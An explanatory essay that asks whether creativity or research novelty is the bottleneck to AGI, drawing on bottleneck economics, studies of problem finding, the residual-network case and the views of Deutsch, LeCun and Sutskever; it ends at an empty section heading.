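# Is creativity the bottleneck in building AGI? Research novelty, engineering skill and the record of AI progress

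## What does it mean to call creativity a bottleneck?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at the level of a capable human. Researchers have never agreed on the wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts that OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, based the definition in its founding charter on economically valuable work, while surveys of experts have often asked about machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and measures them with tests that psychologists use on people. Because the definitions are so loose, people disagree widely about whether AGI is possible or already exists. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) mentions commentators who deny that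 anyone will ever reach AGI. It also mentions others who speculate that some commercial models have already reached a kind of AGI, including Daniela Amodei, president of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

AI companies improve their models with four broad inputs. Compute is the computing power used to train models, run them and carry out experiments. Data is what the models learn from. Engineering labour is the work of writing code, building infrastructure and keeping training runs going across thousands of chips. New ideas change the method, so that the same compute and data yield a better model. Economists track part of this effect as algorithmic efficiency, which rises when a given level of performance takes less training compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the training compute needed to match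 GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That figure combines rare insights with many small fixes, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from originality.

Some researchers think that new ideas are what AGI still lacks. Others think that the ideas mostly exist and that compute, data and engineering decide the pace. The disagreement is hard to follow because people use the phrase "creativity is the bottleneck" for at least three different claims:

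1. The people building AI lack the ideas that AGI requires (the missing-ideas claim).
2. AI systems lack creativity, and for that reason they are not yet AGI (the uncreative-machines claim).
3. AI systems lack the creativity to take over AI research from people (the automation claim).

### How each claim could be true alone

If AGI has to keep learning long after its training ends, and nobody knows how to build a model that does so, then the human builders are missing an idea. Their models would lack the ability to keep learning, but they could still be creative. They could even be inventive enough to do AI research, and one of them might find the method before any human does.

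The claim that machines are uncreative depends on a definition of creativity. Under the standard definition in psychology, an idea is creative if it is both original and effective. In *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, Franceschelli and Musolesi add three grades of creativity from the philosopher Margaret Boden. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. Exploratory creativity finds new things within an existing style or set of rules. Transformational creativity changes the rules, so that people can think what they could not think before. They argue that agents built on large language models can achieve the first two grades but not the third, because a model that samples from patterns in human text stays inside those patterns, even when it writes new tools for itself.

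That verdict rests more on how the models work than on any experiment they failed. Franceschelli and Musolesi call the problem of testing for transformational creativity open and possibly unsolvable. Even if the verdict is right, human builders might already know the remedy, such as a training method they have not yet applied at sufficient scale, and then the missing-ideas claim would be false. The automation claim would be false if AI research could get by without transformational creativity. Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, has taken a similar view, arguing in a newsletter that even "relatively uncreative" systems could push AI forward, only more slowly than systems with novel insights. In a later issue, *Reckoning with the future; and a singularity story*, Clark (2026) forecast AI systems that design their own successors by December 2028.

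The automation claim can be true even if the people who direct AI research well have all the ideas they need and lack only chips. Most definitions of AGI set the bar at the abilities of a well-educated adult, and most such adults could not direct research at a leading AI laboratory. A system could therefore match a well-educated adult at nearly everything and still choose worse experiments than the few people who do that job well.

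The claims are connected, which is probably why people confuse them. Clark put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at about 60%, and gave the need for "creativity and heterodox insights" as the reason for not expecting it sooner. Clark wrote that if it has not happened by then, the failure will reveal a fundamental deficiency in the current approach, and progress will require human invention. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay of June 2026, considers a similar scenario, in which more compute and data cannot produce good research judgement and overcoming that obstacle might require a replacement for the Transformer, the neural-network design behind today's leading models. Both are arguments from the automation claim to the missing-ideas claim, but they need the extra premise that people could not build AGI with the ideas they already had. People did nearly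 all the research behind every leading model up to 2024, so a failure to automate that research would not by itself show that they had run out of ideas.

### Necessary and scarce

Even if AGI requires a new idea, a shortage of ideas may not be what limits progress, because something can be both necessary and plentiful. A laboratory with forty promising proposals and enough chips to test five of them gains almost nothing from a forty-first, even if one of the forty is the idea that AGI requires.

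Anthropic reports that its work with capable models has produced far more new ideas, tools and initiatives than it has capacity to pursue. This is weak evidence that good research ideas are plentiful, because it is one company's account of itself, it covers projects of every kind, and a large number of proposals can hide a shortage of good ones. If three proposals in a thousand would work and nobody can tell which, the laboratory is short of the judgement (researchers often say "taste") to pick them out or the compute to test them all. More brainstorming won't fix that shortage, because the laboratory already has the ideas it needs.

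A bottleneck is the input whose increase would speed progress most, given the present supply of the others. Economists express such effects as elasticities, which Cunningham and colleagues define as the percentage change in an output that follows from a 1% change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. To use invented numbers, if 1% more compute for experiments made progress 0.5% faster, and 1% more original ideas made it 0.1% faster, compute would be the bottleneck, although both inputs would help and both would be necessary. Nobody has a unit for counting original ideas, which is a large part of why the argument persists. Under this definition, the bottleneck can also change over time, because once developers have bought enough chips, another input will limit progress more than compute does.

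Some economists use a stricter definition that concerns the very long run. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) restates one from the economist Restrepo, in which a task is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of the task done, or the value of an extra unit of it, also grows without limit. Original thinking could be a bottleneck in this sense and still have little effect on the speed of AI progress this year.

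### Substitutes, complements and a 100-hour project

How much an input matters after the others become cheap depends on whether the inputs are substitutes or complements. More of one substitute makes up for less of another, as with gas and electricity for heating a house, while complements are of little use without each other, like left and right shoes. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the case for both in AI research. Researchers can substitute thought for compute by picking better experiments and running small trials first. But every idea must eventually be tested, and if the decisive tests are large, no amount of thought can replace them.

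In a 100-hour project, implementation (writing the code, fixing it, and getting the experiment to run) might take 60 hours, and deciding what to do and what the results mean might take the other 40. If an AI tool makes implementation ten times faster, the 60 hours shrink to 6 and the project takes 46 hours, so the team works about 2.2 times as fast as before. Even if implementation became instant, the other 40 hours would remain, so the team could never work more than 2.5 times as fast.

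Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If a share $p$ of the work becomes $N$ times faster, the whole becomes faster by

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/N}.$$

Anthropic reports seeing this effect when it pushed more code around the organisation and human code review became a new bottleneck. In the 100-hour project, implementation takes 60% of the time at first, so a 1% improvement there helps more than a 1% improvement in deciding. After the tenfold speed-up, deciding takes 40 of the 46 hours. The bottleneck is therefore engineering before the tool arrives and judgement afterwards.

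In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) treats the slow share $1-p$ as the novel share of a task, meaning the decisions that an AI agent cannot predict from what it already knows and a human must therefore make. If this share is above zero, human effort grows in proportion to the size of the task. Better agents reduce the effort needed for a task of a given size, but it still grows in proportion. Liang acknowledges that this result follows almost directly from the assumptions. The simulations in the paper use the same assumptions, so they cannot confirm them.

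The assumption that carries the most weight is that deciding and implementing are separate jobs, each of which the team must do in full. Economists relax it with a formula that has an adjustable elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. Let $D$ be the amount of deciding and $M$ the amount of implementation, both equal to 1 at the start. Research output is then

$$R = \left(0.4\,D^{\rho} + 0.6\,M^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}.$$

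A $\sigma$ below 1 makes the two inputs complements, and a $\sigma$ above 1 makes them substitutes. At $\sigma = 1$ the formula becomes $D^{0.4}M^{0.6}$. Setting $\sigma$ to 0.5 reproduces the 100-hour project exactly. At the start all values of $\sigma$ agree that 1% more implementation gives 0.6% more research. They part company once implementation becomes ten times as plentiful:

| $\sigma$ | Research speed after the tenfold gain | Ceiling with unlimited implementation | Effect of 1% more deciding, after the tenfold gain |
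|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 2.2 times | 2.5 times | 0.87% |
| 1 (in between) | 4.0 times | none | 0.40% |
| 2 (substitutes) | 5.3 times | none | 0.17% |

If judgement and engineering are complements, judgement becomes more of a bottleneck as engineering gets easier, but if they are substitutes, it matters less at the margin because the team can do more engineering instead. Nobody has a good estimate of $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution, for deciding and implementing. For the related pair of research compute and human labour, Whitfill and Wu found strong substitutes with one version of their model and near-perfect complements with another.

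### Trying everything

Faster implementation could also replace some of the judgement. Suppose that 30 of the 40 deciding hours go to choosing among ten candidate designs, and the last 10 to working out what the result means. The team could instead build all ten designs and use an automatic score to pick the best. At the original speed, the ten builds would take 600 hours, far too long to justify saving 30 hours of choosing. With implementation ten times faster, the builds would take 60 hours and the project 70, still longer than the 46 hours needed with careful choice. With implementation a hundred times faster, the builds would take 6 hours and the project 16. That is more than six times as fast as the original project, whereas the speedup could not exceed 2.5 times if the team still spent 40 hours deciding. Building all ten designs becomes the faster option once implementation is more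 than 18 times faster.

The ceiling holds only while choosing a design takes less time than trying them all. That depends partly on the number of candidates and on how long it takes to tell a good result from a bad one. With a thousand designs instead of ten, implementation would have to become about 2,000 times faster before trying them all saved time. And if a person had to spend the full 10 hours interpreting each of the ten builds, the project would take 100 hours even with instant implementation, so trying them all would save no time. Liang accepts that automatic tests let an agent correct itself and so reduce the novel share, but argues that some of it remains, because knowing whether an answer is right does not tell anyone what the right answer is. However, if the list of candidates is short and each trial takes almost no time, the team can find the right answer by trying candidates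 until one passes.

The remaining condition concerns the order of experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) treat skill at choosing and reading experiments as a multiplier on compute, so a researcher with twice the skill reaches the same score in half the computing time. Judgement and compute can therefore substitute for each other, up to a point. But Jaffe and Sherburn warn that a longer run and a bigger cluster are not interchangeable, because a longer run gives more rounds of learning from results, while a bigger cluster only gives more experiments per round. The ten candidate designs were all known in advance, but in much research the fifth option becomes visible only after the fourth has failed, so it cannot be tested in parallel with the others. Anthropic notes that running an experiment still uses compute, even though it now takes almost no human time, so a laboratory that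 tries everything may run short of hardware instead of judgement.

In some fields, trying more variations already works. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) describes AI tools for research on the performance of computer systems, where people often stop after a breakthrough but the tools keep testing variations. In one case, the search produced an algorithm better than the best previously known. The paper finds such tools most effective when specifications are clear and goals are well defined, which matches the earlier condition that results be easy to score. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) predicts that easier trials will let researchers pursue more speculative ideas and abandon dead ends sooner, but its figures come from programming and customer support because it lacks a direct measurement in research.

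The ceiling can also rise without brute-force search if AI takes over some of the deciding. If AI did 20 of the 40 hours of deciding in negligible time, the limit with instant implementation would rise from 2.5 times to 5. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this possibility. Its research tasks are always complements, but the share that only humans can do shrinks by a fixed percentage for each 1% advance in AI technology. Someone could therefore accept that judgement and engineering are strict complements and still expect no lasting ceiling, if the human-only share keeps falling.

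## How does original research differ from skilled engineering?

The previous section grouped everything in the 100-hour project except implementation under "deciding". That was a simplification, because choosing a learning rate and choosing what to study are both decisions but require very different amounts of originality. Engineering skill is the ability to build, debug, scale and tune something whose goal and test of success are already set. Research novelty is an original contribution to a question, a method or an explanation. People who work on AI often do both kinds of work, so it makes more sense to compare tasks than job titles.

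### Two tasks in one laboratory

Problem formulation means deciding what the question is and what would count as an answer. An engineer who has to cut the memory that a training run uses by a fifth without changing the results knows from the start what success would look like. A researcher who wants to know why models lose old skills when they learn new ones first has to decide what counts as losing a skill, since a model that answers badly might have lost the knowledge or might have kept it and stopped using it.

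The engineer can check a change in minutes by reading the memory use and comparing the outputs. An explanation of forgetting takes longer to check, because several explanations may fit the same results, and someone has to design an experiment to distinguish between them. One experiment may give an answer within days, but it can take months or years to find out whether the project was worth doing.

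Failure is also less informative for the researcher. If the engineer's change crashes the run, the error log usually shows the faulty line. If a proposed remedy for forgetting doesn't work, the idea may be wrong, the code may have a bug, or the model may be too small for the effect to appear. The researcher learns something only if the experiment can distinguish between these causes.

The payoffs also differ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the engineer makes five improvements a year, each worth 1 unit, while the researcher tries five ideas a year, of which one in a hundred is worth 100 units and the rest nothing. Over ten years each produces 50 units on average, but the researcher has about a 60% chance of producing nothing. Suppose a second researcher's ideas succeed twice as often. After ten years, the second researcher will have more successes than the first only about 47% of the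 time, and fewer about 18% of the time. They tie in the remaining cases, usually at zero. With payoffs like these, even a decade of results can't reliably separate good judgement from luck. Real payoffs are less extreme, because a failed idea often leaves behind a tool or a partial result.

These properties often go together, but they don't have to. A proof in formal logic may take great originality, but a computer can check it in seconds. A laboratory's largest training run is mostly engineering, yet it can take months, and the laboratory may have money for only one attempt. How easily a task can be automated may depend more on how quickly the result can be checked than on how much originality it takes. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) find in *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey of AI tools for research, that current systems are strongest on structured tasks with an external check. If that is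 right, proving a hard theorem could be easier to automate than answering a modest question with no agreed test.

### Finding the problem

In the 1960s the psychologists Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi tried to observe problem formulation directly. Sawyer, in *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity*, describes how they gave each of 31 art students the same 27 objects, including a bunch of grapes, a steel gearshift and a glass prism. Each student had an hour to arrange some of the objects and draw a still life. About half chose quickly and spent the hour drawing a picture they already seemed to have in mind. The others picked objects up, rearranged them, erased and started again, some for as long as 50 minutes.

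Art critics judged the explorers' drawings more original. Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi traced 27 of the students five years after they graduated and found that the explorers had done far better by measures such as gallery shows and sales. Of the 11 students who had explored least, eight had given up art. Csikszentmihalyi wrote that the ability to formulate problems seems to be "a faculty of a different order" from reasoning.

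The experiment doesn't establish that much, because the sample was small and a student who cared more about art might both explore longer and stay in the profession. Art also has no equivalent of the wrong answer, whereas a scientist can formulate a beautiful problem and turn out to be mistaken. The study does show that people given the same task differ visibly in how much of it they treat as open. Getzels later classified problems along these lines. In a presented problem, the formulation and the method both already exist. edCircuit's *Connecting Creativity and Problem Finding & Solving* gives the example of a teacher's question about the price of three apples and two oranges. A discovered problem is one that the solver has to notice.

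Boden divides creative work differently, into three grades. An engineer who varies a network's depth and width explores a space of designs that other people defined. Someone who borrows a component from another field combines familiar ideas. Both can be creative by her standard without posing a new question.

The historian Thomas Kuhn made a comparable distinction for whole disciplines in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). In Kuhn's normal science, researchers solve puzzles within an accepted framework, and they largely agree on which puzzles are worth solving and what a solution would look like. In a scientific revolution, they replace the framework after accumulating results that don't fit it, and their standards for a good answer also change. Most published research is normal science, so like engineering it has the advantage of a test that people agreed on beforehand.

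The missing-ideas claim therefore has a mild and a severe version. In the mild version, AGI needs one more method that scores better on tests researchers already trust, so laboratories can recognise it. In the severe version, AGI needs something closer to a revolution, and laboratories might try the right idea but discard it because they scored it on the wrong test.

### Simon's objection

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who helped to found AI research, denied that any sharp line separates these kinds of work. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, began with six features that people had proposed as marks of a well-structured problem:

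1. A definite test exists for any proposed solution, and a machine could apply it.
2. The solver can represent the starting point, the goal and every state in between.
3. The solver can represent every permitted move, and every move worth considering.
4. The solver can represent any knowledge it might acquire about the problem.
5. If the problem involves the outside world, the solver's picture of how the world responds is completely accurate.
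6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation.

Hardly any real problem meets all these conditions. A proof can be definitively checked, but a mathematician looking for one may borrow an analogy from a different proof, which breaks the fourth condition if the problem was supposed to contain all relevant knowledge from the start. In chess, a best move exists in principle, but working it out is impractical, so players rely on rough evaluations and have to revise the problem whenever the opponent does something unexpected. Simon concluded that all real-world problems are ill-structured, and that people have formalised some of them for a solver.

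Simon's main example of ill-structured work was an architect designing a house. The client supplies a budget and a rough list of needs, which leaves nearly everything open. The architect breaks the house into parts, and each part brings further requirements to mind. Heating, for instance, raises the questions of how cold it will get outside and how much heat the walls will lose. At any moment the architect is working on a small, fairly well-structured problem, but that problem keeps changing as the architect remembers other requirements. The British navy took a similar approach to designing battleships, dividing an ill-structured problem into well-structured stages. Some fourteen departments contributed requirements in turn and then met to settle the conflicts.

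On Simon's account, formulating a problem takes ordinary problem solving plus a large memory that supplies new considerations at the right time. He saw no reason to think that AI would need concepts "as yet uninvented and unknown" to handle such problems. He rejected the missing-ideas claim early, when computers still played chess badly.

Csikszentmihalyi disagreed, and *The Systems Model of Creativity* (2014), a volume of his collected works, contains a reply to Simon titled "Solving a Problem is Not Finding a New One". Two Berkeley planners, Rittel and Webber, raised a different objection in the same year as Simon's paper. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), they called problems of social policy "wicked" because nobody can describe them definitively and a plural society has no undisputed public good. A larger memory would not help with that, because people disagree about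 the goals. This is less of a problem in most AI research, where everyone can at least agree that a lower error rate is better, but the argument over what counts as AGI is somewhat like a wicked problem.

The architect example is also rather favourable to Simon. Architects already know that houses need heating, and can check a handbook if they forget. The difficult case for Simon's theory is a consideration that is in nobody's memory and no handbook. Simon did allow for learning from the outside world. In his account, a robot whose plan fails can revise its picture of its surroundings and even the laws of nature it assumes. But he didn't explain how the robot would pick out the relevant feature, leaving that to research on perception. He also conceded that a solver interprets new information through the concepts it already has, which tends to preserve the existing formulation of the problem.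 Boden's transformational creativity and Kuhn's revolutions have to overcome that tendency.

Simon also conceded that much of the effort in problem solving goes into giving a problem structure. Some people said that this was the only real work. He and his collaborator Allen Newell replied that, if so, only the first puzzle in a series would be difficult, since the solver could reuse its structure for the rest. Their reply shows that solving also takes work, but not that it is the same sort of work as structuring. According to Ohlsson (2012), in *The Problems with Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell's approach dominated the psychology of problem solving for more than three decades and lost its leading role in the early 1990s. That decline doesn't show that the approach was wrong. Simon's case against a sharp boundary seems sound, and it is compatible with large differences in how much structure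 a person has to supply.

### Taste, and whether ideas are the hard part

If problems vary in how much structure they come with, researchers need judgement throughout a project, and this is what they usually mean by research taste. It includes problem selection, which means choosing what to work on and knowing when to leave the plan to follow up an odd result. It also includes experimental design, which means choosing an experiment whose outcome will separate one explanation from another, and interpretation, which means working out what a result implies and what else could have caused it. Experimental taste covers design and interpretation, once the problem is fixed.

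People probably learn to design experiments faster than they learn to choose problems, because they get feedback more often. Someone who runs an experiment every two days has about 180 chances a year to learn whether their experiments were well designed, while someone who picks a new project every six months has two chances a year to learn about picking projects, and the results may come late. A good mentor can criticise a choice before the results are in, so taste in problems is at least partly teachable. Scarce feedback should also make problem selection harder than experimental design for an AI system to learn by trial and error, and harder for anyone to measure in such a system.

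Dettmers, a deep-learning researcher, argues in a blog post that filtering ideas is a more important part of creativity in research than producing them. Children beat adults at listing uses for a brick, and physicists regularly hear from undergraduates who think they have unified gravity with quantum mechanics. These undergraduates lack the knowledge to see which ideas the existing equations rule out. Dettmers adds that this filter gets stricter as a field matures. In a young field, he writes, almost anything is worth trying, but in machine translation it takes a team with a lot of computing power to find and verify an idea that yields a tiny improvement.

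The earlier example of a laboratory with three good proposals in a thousand supports Dettmers up to a point, because more ideas help only a laboratory that can choose well among them. Suppose the laboratory has enough compute to test 50 proposals. If it picks at random, it can expect 0.15 successes. Doubling the list to 2,000 proposals, six of them good, doesn't change that number, but judgement that makes each pick twice as likely to be good raises it to 0.3. With perfect judgement, the laboratory would find all three good proposals on the original list and all six on the longer one.

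Dettmers accepts a version of this in a reply to a reader, saying there is strong evidence that the most creative people also have the most ideas, and that most of their failures go unpublished. The calculation also applies only if at least one proposal on the list works. If every proposal rests on the same mistaken assumption, better selection won't help, and somebody has to reformulate the problem.

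### Residual networks

Formulation, invention and engineering are all visible in image recognition research in 2015. A deep neural network passes an image through a stack of layers, each transforming the output of the one before. The leading networks had between 16 and 30 layers, and the evidence suggested that more would be better, but very deep networks were hard to train. Researchers had already tried many remedies, which Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015) list in *Training Very Deep Networks*. These included better optimisation algorithms, more careful starting weights, new activation functions, training networks one layer at a time, using a shallow network to teach a deeper one, and adding connections that skip layers.

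*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) started from a strange result. On a small set of images, a plain network with 56 layers did worse than one with 20. The deeper network had a higher error even on its training images, so the cause was not overfitting, in which a large network memorises its training images and then fails on new ones.

He and colleagues then made an argument that needs no experiment. If you copy the layers of the shallower network and add layers that pass their input through unchanged, the resulting deeper network performs exactly as well. A deeper network with training error at least as low must therefore exist, but the training procedure was failing to find it. They had recast the difficulty as one of optimisation, and this step is the clearest case of problem formulation in their work. They also showed experimental taste in choosing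 which explanations to rule out. They trained for three times as long, and the problem remained. They then checked that the training signal was not fading on its way back through the layers, which had been the classic explanation for such failures.

The invention followed closely from the argument. If layers have trouble learning to do nothing, a designer can make doing nothing easy. Let $\mathcal{H}(x)$ be the transformation that a few layers ought to learn from their input $x$. He and colleagues had the layers learn only the difference,

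$$\mathcal{F}(x) = \mathcal{H}(x) - x,$$

and used a shortcut connection to add $x$ back, so that the output is $\mathcal{F}(x) + x$. To pass the input through unchanged, the layers now only have to push their weights towards zero.

To test the shortcut, they trained plain and residual networks of the same size on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories. The percentages are the share of validation images on which the network's first guess was wrong:

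| | 18 layers | 34 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 27.94% | 28.54% |
| Residual network | 27.88% | 25.03% |

Adding layers made the plain network worse and the residual network better. The shortcuts in this comparison add no parameters and almost no computation, so size can't explain the difference.

Kaiming He and colleagues then did a good deal of engineering. They normalised the signal after every convolution, trained on batches of 256 images for up to 600,000 steps, and cut the learning rate tenfold whenever progress stalled. For their deepest networks, they redesigned the basic block to limit training time. The resulting 152-layer network still needed less computation than the older, much shallower VGG networks. A combination of six residual networks won the 2015 ImageNet competition, with the right label missing from its top five guesses on only 3.57% of test images.

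Credit for the improvement is hard to divide between invention (the shortcut) and engineering (the added depth), because each made the other more useful. At 34 layers, the shortcut cut the error by 3.5 percentage points. Going from there to 152 layers, with redesigned blocks and slightly different shortcuts, cut it by another 3.6 points, to 21.43%. The two gains are about equal, but the added depth would probably have increased the error without the shortcut, and the shortcut alone would have delivered only half the total gain. It is just as hard to sort the changes behind record training speeds into ideas and engineering.

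The invention was also less solitary than this account suggests. Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber had described a similar design in *Highway Networks* (2015), seven months before the residual paper appeared. They took their inspiration from long short-term memory, an older type of network that uses adjustable gates to preserve information over time. A highway layer computes

$$y = H(x)\,T(x) + x\,(1 - T(x)),$$

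where the gate $T(x)$ lies between 0 and 1. Near 0 the layer copies its input, and near 1 it behaves like an ordinary layer. On a dataset of handwritten digits, Srivastava and colleagues found that plain networks got much worse between 20 and 100 layers, while highway networks held steady. With 100 layers, the highway network's training error was more than a hundred times lower than the plain network's.

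Kaiming He and colleagues cite the work on highway networks and credit it as one of two earlier reports that accuracy falls with depth. They removed the gates, leaving a shortcut that is always open and has nothing to learn. They also showed accuracy still improving at more than 100 layers, which highway networks had not done. Shortcut connections themselves were decades old. By Boden's grades this looks like combination and exploration, and by Kuhn's standard it was normal science, since ImageNet supplied the test. Even Simon's scheme fits fairly well, since a surprising experiment prompted a change to the problem and a component came from memory. Evidently, a result can matter a great deal without being original in the most demanding sense. However, a published paper presents its steps in a tidy order, which may not be the order in which anyone thought of them.

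### When engineering raises the question

Nobody could have asked why very deep networks had a high training error until networks with dozens of layers began to converge. That required better starting weights and ways to normalise the signal between layers, both of which solved a practical problem. The other earlier report that He and colleagues cite is a paper by two of them, He and Sun, on convolutional networks with a limited time budget. They had run into the problem while working on an engineering constraint.

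Srivastava and colleagues built the gates in highway networks to make training easier, but they also used them to study what a trained network had learned. Forcing a layer's gate shut makes the layer copy its input, so they could switch off one layer at a time and measure how much worse the network performed. They did this to find out whether a deep network really uses its depth or behaves like a much shallower one.

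Dettmers thinks that good hardware has also driven much of the innovation in deep learning because it lets people test more ideas quickly, but he warns that too much computing power can stifle creativity. His example of using scale creatively is an early Google project that trained a network on a large collection of unlabeled YouTube videos to see how the features it learned related to the data.

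He and colleagues also extended their own design to 1,202 layers, which produced a new puzzle. The network trained without difficulty and reached a training error below 0.1%, but it misclassified 7.93% of new images, compared with 6.43% for a network of 110 layers. This time the likely cause was overfitting, and they left the remedy to future work.

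## Does AGI need new ideas, or more of what already works?

The residual shortcut was a small idea that let researchers scale up a great deal. People disagree over whether the remaining steps to AGI will take ideas of about that size, much larger ones, or only more compute and data for existing methods (scaling). *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a July 2026 article from the AI news site Transformer, found little hard evidence that scaling would stop working soon. It attributed the opposing view to a hunch that such a crude strategy couldn't produce superintelligence, though the people who hold that view include pioneers of deep learning and have arguments for it.

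### A theory of how minds create knowledge

David Deutsch, a physicist who helped to found quantum computing, thinks that AGI needs a breakthrough in philosophy. In the essay "Creative Blocks" (2012), he argued that AGI must be possible, because a universal computer can simulate any physical process and a working brain is a physical process, but that nobody can write the program because nobody knows how a mind comes up with an explanation. Deutsch follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people form theories by guessing and then criticising and testing their guesses, not by extracting theories from data. The essay compares AGI research with expecting skyscrapers to learn to fly "if we build them tall enough", a passage quoted in the blog post *Aeon Magazine* (2014).

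Deutsch (2019) has a narrower idea of AGI than most people. He reserves the word "thinking" for processes that can create explanatory knowledge, and argues that AGI research should seek that ability. By this definition, a system that did nearly every office job by applying existing knowledge would not be an AGI.

Language models haven't changed Deutsch's mind. In Sana's *The beginning of infinity*, a 2025 podcast interview, he said that they let him write perhaps twice as fast and that he hopes they will go further. But he also said that their direction is "almost the opposite" of the one that leads to AGI. He sees no sign of AGI yet. For him, the sign would be a book or paper that explains what general intelligence is, so that somebody could then program it.

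Deutsch's view is therefore hard to test, because no achievement by a machine would supply the missing theory. The Decoder's *true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed a test for a future model, Deutsch replied that nobody can test for AGI the way they test software. He argued that we know people are general intelligences from their stories, and above all from how they choose their motivations.

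The theory may not have to come first. Evolution produced human minds without one, and engineers built steam engines long before physicists could explain them properly. The skyscraper comparison is also unproven. Height contributes nothing to flight, but nobody has shown that the same is true of scale and the ability to explain things.

Deutsch also claimed in 2012 that the field had made no progress in six decades. In *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a LessWrong forum discussion, an early commenter objected that probabilistic graphical models, which represent how uncertain facts depend on each other, were an important advance. One could also argue that guessing isn't mysterious, since a program could list every possible theory, shortest first, and eventually reach the right one. This would take far too long, but engineers know how to improve efficiency gradually. Deutsch could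 answer that the program must also recognise a good explanation when thousands of theories fit the same data, and nobody has an automatic test for that. He conceded in the essay that only one idea might be missing, though he expected it to be one of the best ideas ever.

### Learning from less

Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, left Meta to build "world models" at a startup, AMI, because he thinks language models are a dead end. He made the claim again in a Paris lecture in September 2026, saying that language models are not a viable path to systems with human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026).

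Part of LeCun's argument is about data. Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun* reports his estimate that a typical language model trains on about 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take a person 400,000 years to read at twelve hours a day. By his figures, a four-year-old has taken in more raw data through sight and touch. He concludes that text provides too little data for learning how the physical world works.

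This comparison is loose, because most of what the eye takes in each second repeats the second before. Children born blind also grow up to be generally intelligent. Even if text contains too little information, developers already train transformers on images, sound and video, so the shortage doesn't by itself rule out the architecture.

LeCun therefore needs a second argument, about how to learn from video. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token. A model that tries to predict the next frame of a video has to guess millions of pixels, including details that nobody could predict, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree. LeCun's alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts a summary instead. Let $x$ be what the system has seen, $y$ what it has to predict, $f$ a network that turns either into a short list of numbers, and $g$ a network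 that makes the prediction. Training reduces

$$\lVert g(f(x)) - f(y) \rVert^2 .$$

Because $f$ also learns, it can leave out the leaves and keep the approaching car. But it could also give every scene the same summary, which would make the error zero without the system learning anything useful, so designers have to add something to prevent this. JEPA is new in the same sense as residual networks were, and it is still deep learning.

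Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), thinks the fundamental problem is generalisation. In his interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, but Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first.

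People may learn quickly because evolution has prepared them to. A teenager can learn to drive in ten hours partly because hundreds of millions of years of evolution shaped human vision and movement. Sutskever accepts this explanation for driving but not for mathematics or programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. If people learn those quickly as well, he argues, they must have a better general method of learning, and researchers could find it. That doesn't quite follow, because people may learn mathematics with older abilities, such as language and spatial reasoning. Sutskever also mentions that neurons may do more computing than scientists think, in which case some of the human advantage would come from compute rather than from an idea that nobody has had.

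Sutskever calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Now that compute is so large, he doubts a hundred times more would transform everything, and he thinks the field needs research again. Newspapers took this to mean that scaling was over. Two days after reporting the interview, The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) added his clarification that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing.

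Sutskever also argued that researchers can test a new idea with modest compute. AlexNet, the network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, used two graphics chips, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. Patel objected that people became convinced of the transformer only as they tested it at larger and larger scales. He asked how SSI, if it had fifty ideas, would know which was the next transformer. Sutskever replied that SSI had enough compute to convince itself and others.

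In July 2026 SSI announced a partnership with the chip maker Nvidia that should increase its training capacity tenfold. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) quotes Sutskever as saying that SSI has research that deserves scaling up. By his account, SSI had found something worth scaling within about eight months of the interview, and it now wanted much more computing power. Outsiders can't check this, because SSI has released no product and given no public demonstration. Nvidia invested after seeing the research, which is some evidence for his claim, but Nvidia also profits when laboratories buy more chips.

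### The bitter lesson and the scaling hypothesis

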